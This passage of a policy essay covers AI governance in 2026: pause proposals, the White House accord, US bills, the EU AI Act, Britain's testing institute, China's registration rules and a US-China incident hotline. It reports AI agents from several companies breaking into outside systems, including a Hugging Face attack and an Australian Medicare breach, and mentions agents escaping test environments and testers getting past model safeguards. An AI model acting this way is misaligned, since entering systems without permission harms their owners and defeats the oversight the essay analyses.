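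Other companies besides OpenAI had such problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta also disclosed an incident.

Amodei published his essay on September 12. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thinks that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. He therefore wants companies to slow down, though not to stop training models, and proposes three steps:

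1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks already work alongside government supervisors in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

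Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The other steps depend on it, because a company will not slow down for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals have. A training run, unlike a published experiment, can stay secret for months. The second step also needs government help, probably because competition law restricts agreements among rivals.

Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment research, which tries to make models do what people intend, could greatly reduce the danger. His own objection to the 2023 letter no longer applies, because today's models are capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers could learn from.

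### Distrust, capture and China

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, endorsed the possibility of a pause that weekend. Stock markets dipped on the Monday. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that the chance of quick action had gone by Tuesday, and blames a lack of trust in the companies.

Anthropic was then about to seek $100 billion from investors at a valuation of $2 trillion. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, accepted that Amodei was sincere but noted that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business. Critics also doubted that the proposed evaluators were independent. Anthropic had suggested METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, but critics pointed to METR's financial and personal ties with the company.

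David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the push for regulation an attempt at regulatory capture. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Compliance costs strengthen this argument. A $20 million audit is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million.

Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on its design. Requiring every company to halve its speed would leave the ranking unchanged, but limiting only the most capable models would let smaller companies catch up. The state laws reduce the risk of protecting the leaders by exempting small companies from their heaviest duties. Sacks's objection is therefore a reason to keep the leading companies from writing the rules, but it does not show that every slowdown would help them.

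Chinese competition is a harder problem for proposals to slow AI development. Few people expected China to join a voluntary pause, and Trump rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Many American businesses also run Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and adapt, because they are cheap. Olson notes that AI controls might lead to restrictions on these models, which would turn their American users against the controls.

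Congress did not act either. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported no consensus on Capitol Hill and continued opposition from Trump. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that a Senate committee was holding bipartisan talks, which OpenAI supported more than other companies did. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News).

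### Four layers and no penalty

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new official term for AI. It fills one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks other systems
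- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems

Repeated checks are more useful when they are independent. Suppose the internal team and the outside auditor each miss one serious fault in five. If they work separately, both will miss only one in 25, but if the auditor sees only what the internal team provides, both could miss the same one in five. The board committee would then not hear about those faults from either.

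The accord leaves those details to the companies, which is the main complaint in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026). The accord also sets no penalty. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders, according to The News International. The signatories agreed to keep meeting to develop standards and accepted in the text that laws might eventually make sense.

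*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled. The two men had wanted different things, and the accord supports something like Amodei's evaluators but does not address speed. On the same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This gave people more reason to doubt the accord's internal controls than any other part of it.

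Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the Treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

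The 2023 letter came mostly from outsiders, and the companies ignored it. In 2026 the companies' own leaders asked for a slower pace, after incidents they could describe in detail, but the agreement they then signed did not slow anyone down.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay.

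Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He wants a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how far AI may improve itself without people and control the pace of development. To limit self-improvement, he suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait.

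The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modeled these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results:

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
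| | AI that automates nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| | AI that automates nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay probably does so little because research continues during it. Whatever Anthropic's researchers discover in those weeks can go into the model when training begins, and other companies keep working too. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, and the estimates for the waiting periods are very uncertain. The delay could also help in ways the forecast does not count, for example if better security stops someone from stealing the model.

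Lifland and his colleagues want to go much further. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

The main disagreement is over how long safety research will take. If the United States were nine months ahead of China, it could slow down by nine months without falling behind, and Amodei's approach would work if that were enough time to make AI safe. If safety took five years, the country would need another 51 months, which it could get only through an agreement with China. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years. Amodei writes less about China in his essay, although he also wants international coordination.

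Pausing before China has agreed to do the same would reduce the lead that might persuade China to negotiate. But Chinese leaders have little reason to believe in American restraint while every American company is racing. Anthropic's delay is too short to test either idea.

### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on November 3 and will take control in January 2027. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported a month before the election that AI industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

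AI probably decided few races. The newsletter Transformer found little sign that AI had changed votes outside some local contests and ballot measures, although candidates backed by the industry's campaign groups did badly and those backed by safety groups did well. The result makes a federal law much more likely, but it would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

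By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. Transformer reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
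| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm their models cause unintentionally, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those parts would begin in September 2028, a year after the latest date by which Amodei feared a swarm could take over much of the internet. The delay is reasonable because a new regulator needs time to hire people, but it would also be a consequence of the country not having built up CAISI earlier.

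### Individualism

Federal policy looks like what one would expect from an individualist political culture. Presidents of both parties, Biden and Trump, obtained voluntary promises from AI companies. Even Biden's order asked companies for information but did not require them to wait for permission. The state laws fit this reading better than they first appear to, because they let each company write its own safety framework. At every level of government, companies may usually proceed unless someone stops them.

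Libertarians defend that default on principle. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, generally opposes restricting a technology before it has done harm. The best libertarian argument against a pause concerns government power more than risk. To enforce one, officials would have to monitor private computers to find out who is training which models, and decide which research may go ahead. They might keep those powers after the pause ended, and the largest companies would have a strong incentive to influence how officials used them. Wildavsky's point about the benefits lost to delay would also apply. Laws already punish companies that cause harm.

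The summer's attacks make the last step doubtful. American computer crime law mainly punishes people who break into systems on purpose, and nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. A victim could still sue for negligence, but only after the damage was done, as safety advocates told Sacks when he made a similar argument. The worry about official power is harder to dismiss, but it applies much more to a pause than to a law that only requires companies to publish their plans.

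Individualism has more serious problems as an explanation of what governments have done. Americans do not seem content with self-policing. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that The News International cites, three-quarters said that AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. New York and Illinois, both individualistic states in Elazar's scheme, passed two of the three frontier laws. The FDA's history also shows that American culture does not rule out licensing. The drug laws followed deaths, whereas the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, and that difference may matter more than any general attitude to government.

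### Capacity and will

A supporter of the capacity explanation could say that the federal government left AI to the companies because nobody else could check it. CAISI cannot compel anyone, and a licensing system would need many more testers than $10 million could pay for. The states also chose rules they could enforce with few experts, and towns used zoning powers they already had. This suggests that capacity affects the kind of rule a government adopts.

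Regulatory capacity explains less about whether the federal government acts at all. The United States has national laboratories, intelligence agencies and some of the world's best AI researchers, and Congress could give CAISI more authority with a single law. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as a test of Washington's "willingness and ability" to respond. Willingness seems to have been the larger problem, because the White House opposed new regulation and proposed to override the states without creating a regulator.

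### Distrust of the companies

Distrust of AI developers should lead people to demand rules, and it may have helped to produce them in the states. In Washington it also worked against the companies' own proposal, because people who think AI companies are dishonest have reason to suspect any regulation those companies recommend. But some of the loudest critics were investors and users of open-weight models, whose interests would have led them to oppose the proposal even if they had trusted Amodei completely.

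An outside regulator could resolve this, because people would not have to rely on the companies or evaluators close to them. Many Americans do not trust the government to regulate AI either, and in the Pew survey Democrats were less trusting than Republicans. Democrats in Congress nevertheless lead the push for a federal regulator. They may distrust the current administration but still want an agency that will outlast it.

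Party control explains much of this record more simply than culture does. Democrats governed all three states with frontier AI laws, and federal policy changed direction when a Republican president took office. But party does not explain why nearly every Republican senator voted against preemption in 2025. The next Congress will help to test these explanations. If Democrats pass one of the stronger bills and Trump vetoes it, the obstacle will have been the president more than American culture. If Democrats control both houses and still prefer voluntary promises, individualism will look like a better explanation than it does now.

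## Artificial intelligence in Europe, Britain, China and elsewhere

While Congress debates whether to create an AI regulator, other governments have made very different arrangements. The European Union created an office with strong legal powers. Britain hired expert testers but gave them almost no powers. China makes companies register AI services before offering them to the public.

| | European Union | Britain | China |
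|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Can test general-purpose models, fine their makers and take models off the market | Cannot demand access to a model or delay its release | Can stop a public AI service from launching |
| Technical staff and money | More than 125 people in 2025, including many lawyers and policy specialists | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year | National and provincial internet regulators, with no comparable budget figure |
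| Public trust | 53% trust the EU to regulate AI (median of 25 countries) | 88% want officials to be able to stop a harmful AI product | 72% trust AI |
| By December 2026 | Bans and duties for general-purpose models in force, most high-risk rules postponed | Testing under way, promised law repeatedly put off | Registration in force since 2023, export controls in draft |

The trust figures come from Pew, a 2025 survey by Britain's Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, and a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman. They measure different things, so they cannot show which public trusts its regulator most.

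### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do:

- It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior and reading employees' emotions at work.
- *High-risk* uses include hiring, lending, policing and safety parts in products such as toys. Companies must manage the risks, check their data, keep records and let people oversee the system.
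- Chatbots must tell users that they are machines, and companies must label deepfakes.
- Most other uses face no new duties.

General-purpose models have separate rules, because one model can serve thousands of uses. Their makers must document how the model works, explain it to the companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Makers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft of the models.

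The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order changes to it and remove it from the EU market. It can also fine the model's maker up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum is far higher than New York's for a first violation.

The EU's AI Office has too few technical staff to make full use of its authority. In 2025 it offered about €9 million in contracts to outside evaluators, which should help. It also relies on a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can meet their legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that did not sign must still obey the law, but the office has to check for itself whether they do.

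### What Europe postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules until standards and other guidance were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament approved an amended version the following June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release. National governments gave the final approval later that month (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The adopted law turned the two deadlines into fixed starting dates:

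| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child abuse images | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

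The official reason for the delay was a lack of capacity. A company can show that a high-risk system complies by following official technical standards, but these were unfinished. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Setting up national authorities to enforce the rules had also proved difficult. The missed deadlines came before the proposal, so they could have caused it.

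Industry pressure also preceded the delay. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause, then proposed the delay four months later.

The companies had also asked to postpone the duties for general-purpose models, but those duties took effect on time. No official standards exist for them either, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Company pressure and the lack of standards were therefore not enough to delay these duties, perhaps because companies could follow the code of practice instead. It may also have mattered that the high-risk rules affect thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers, whereas most of the leading general-purpose models come from American companies.

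A changed view of the risks explains less. If European governments had decided that AI was safer than they had thought, they would probably have repealed duties instead of postponing them. They also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people, months after Musk's Grok chatbot produced large numbers of sexualized images of women. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy professor Philip Haynes, links the changes to a debate about how to balance innovation and competitiveness with public protection. Europeans seem to have become more worried about falling behind without becoming less worried about AI.

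The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". This supports the view that Europe kept the substance of the law and delayed its application. But the new dates will apply whether or not the standards are ready. If they are not, Europe will have to enforce the rules without them or postpone again, as Switzerland has done with its moratorium on GM crops.

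### Experts without authority

Britain started by building expertise within government. In 2023 it gave a new taskforce £100 million and put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute offered higher pay than most of the civil service and hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its yearly budget is roughly what the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI, the American testing body.

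The institute's staff try to get models to help with cyberattacks or making biological weapons. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reported getting around the safeguards of every system it tested. But its experts needed about ten minutes to do this with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Some companies had clearly improved their safeguards, although the report cannot show how much of this was due to the institute.

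Like CAISI, the institute can test models only with their makers' consent and cannot punish a company that ignores its warnings. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it then repeatedly delayed the bill.

Separating expertise from authority has advantages. Britain could start testing within months, without waiting for Parliament to pass a law. Companies may also speak more freely to people who cannot punish them. But the companies decide what to do with the test results.

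Suppose that 100 models have a dangerous flaw. Expert testers without legal powers find it in 90, and companies fix half of those, so 45 models become safe. A regulator with strong powers but weaker expertise finds the flaw in 50 models and can make companies fix all 50. The results are similar, but expert testers with legal powers would have made 90 models safe. Bach and Newman's formula, in which capacity is zero without authority, therefore understates Britain's capacity, but they are right that expertise and authority achieve more together.

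In Britain in the 1980s, a voluntary authority approved embryo research for several years before Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which had legal powers. The AI Security Institute could develop in the same way, but it belongs to a government department that also promotes the AI industry. If it gained the power to block models while it stayed there, it would have the same conflict of interest as the American Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

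### Registration in China

The European Commission's *AI Act* describes the EU law of the same name as the first legal framework on AI. The law is broader than any of China's AI rules, but China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the EU law entered into force.

A Chinese company that offers a chatbot or image generator to the public must carry out a security assessment and register the service if the service could influence public opinion. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, interprets this condition broadly. A national standard describes the tests. The company draws a sample of at least 300 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of a sample of harmless questions, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

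China's list of AI risks includes discrimination and privacy violations, but political content is prominent. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. In the first part of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, it took action against more than 3,500 apps and other AI products. China therefore enforces more of its AI rules than the EU or Britain does.

A regulator can enforce many rules and still leave some dangers uncovered. For example, testing whether a chatbot refuses political questions reveals little about whether an AI agent might escape from its test environment. The rules also exempt research and services that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory can train and study a powerful model without registering it.

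### Does a strong state make control easy?

In June 2025 several leading Chinese AI companies switched off image recognition during the national university entrance exams, so that students could not photograph questions and get answers. Many people assume that China can control AI easily because its culture is collectivist and its state is strong. The pause is the best evidence of the state's strength, but it worked because it lasted only a few days, involved a few large companies and placed little burden on them.

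A long pause would conflict with China's aim to be the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. The Cyberspace Administration's draft rules on generative AI, published in April 2023, would have made companies guarantee that their training data were truthful. The final version required only that companies take effective steps to improve the data. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that such rules look strict but are lenient toward industry because the government wants it to grow.

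Chinese companies also release many open-weight models. A company cannot withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it, and those people can train it to answer questions that the registered version refuses.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not foreigners' use of it through a website or app. Technology already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licenses. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. But the controls restrict who outside China gets the technology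 and don't limit how fast Chinese companies develop it, so they are closer to the American restrictions on chips than to a pause.

South Korea is a good test of the cultural half of the claim, because Hofstede gave it an individualism score of 18, close to China's 20. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies must label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as medical care and lending, but they do not need permission to launch a chatbot. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. Japan scored 46, which is also well below the United States' score. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties, and officials who find a harmful use can only investigate, advise the company and ask it to cooperate.

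China's political system seems to matter much more than collectivism. Even a strong state controls AI easily only where control does not interfere with its other goals.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia scored 90 for individualism, one point below the United States, but in December 2025 it became the first country to ban children under 16 from major social media platforms. That month, its government dropped a plan for mandatory AI safeguards and decided to rely mainly on existing laws.

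In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

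Australia's culture and regulatory capacity cannot have changed much in those months. The breach gave voters an easily understood example involving their own medical system and a foreign company. The late warning probably did as much political damage as the breach, and a reporting deadline like New York's 72 hours would directly address that delay. Parliament has yet to vote on the plans, however, and the industry will have time to lobby before it does.

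### Income, research and centralized governance

Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, asked why some governments concentrate AI governance in central agencies while others share it with local governments, companies and researchers. They compared eight countries on three possible causes: income per person, capacity for AI research, and ethical risk. They measured ethical risk by combining reported AI incidents with inequalities in internet access.

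They used *fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis*, a version of the method that Denford and colleagues applied to the American states. Instead of a yes or no, each country gets a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs to a group, such as countries with strong research. A score of 0.5 means that it is neither in nor out. For a combination of two conditions, the country gets the lower of its two scores. The scores for the main result were:

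| | High income and strong research | Decentralized governance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| China | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Germany | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Singapore | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| France | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| India | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Brazil | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Russia | 0.05 | 0.02 |

If the combination is enough to produce decentralized governance, every country should score at least as high in the second column as in the first. *Consistency* measures how nearly this is true. It adds up the lower of each country's two scores and divides by the total of the first column:

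2.91 / 3.38 ≈ 0.86

This is above the usual minimum of 0.8, so Sun and Chen conclude that rich countries with strong AI research tend to decentralize. Singapore is the main exception. They also find two routes to centralized governance: high income combined with weak research, as in Russia and Brazil, and weak research combined with high ethical risk, as in India.

China's score is the most surprising number in the table. The measure counts local AI policies, the participation of companies and other groups, and open models and datasets, all of which China has in abundance. Shanghai and Shenzhen do run their own AI policies. But Chinese local governments answer to the national leadership, which can overrule them. If we gave China 0.10 for decentralization instead of 0.97, consistency would fall to

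2.21 / 3.38 ≈ 0.65

and the main result would disappear. It therefore depends heavily on whether an active local government counts as an independent one.

Sun and Chen also call high income a necessary condition for decentralization, but seven of the eight countries count as more rich than poor, so almost any outcome would appear to require high income. Their main result changed when they raised the minimum consistency to 0.85, because a country then also needed high ethical risk to reach decentralized governance. Some of the measures also overlap. A country that develops many AI systems gets credit for research and is also likely to have many open models, which count toward decentralization.

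The study suggests that governments that are good at AI have an economic reason to involve companies in governing it. But research capacity is different from regulatory capacity, and decentralized rules are not necessarily weak. The scores do not measure whether any of the eight governments could find and stop a dangerous model.

### The American and Chinese hotline

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The presidents' summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). Instead, each government announced the channel in its own statement (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

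The main purpose of quickly warning another government that an AI agent has escaped is to prevent mistaken retaliation. If an AI system interfered with a country's nuclear command network, its leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

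The difficulty is that an attacker could send the same message. Suppose that American officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. The Chinese government would report 90% of accidents, but it would also falsely call 60% of its attacks accidents. After a message, the chance that the intrusion really was an accident is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

so the message has barely helped. If the government would lie about only 10% of attacks, the chance rises to 90%. Technical records could make a message more believable, but they might also reveal secrets about the model or the network. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that mistrust, along with accusations of AI theft, stands in the way of cooperation.

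Silence is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed or that somebody is hiding an incident. Governments also depend on companies to tell them what their models have done. If OpenAI takes months to report an incident to the US government, the government cannot warn China any sooner, even with a good hotline. As of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

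The two governments have since discussed wider cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that he expected them to share good practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At that summit, in Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The same week, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

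The two governments cannot use the hotline to check the military promise, because nobody outside an army can see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice. They also cannot use it to find out whether either country has slowed its AI development. But the hotline could help them judge each other's honesty if they use it for small incidents first. When a Chinese company's agent breaks into an American network, American investigators can compare the Chinese government's explanation with the evidence on that network, and Chinese investigators can do the same when the agent is American.
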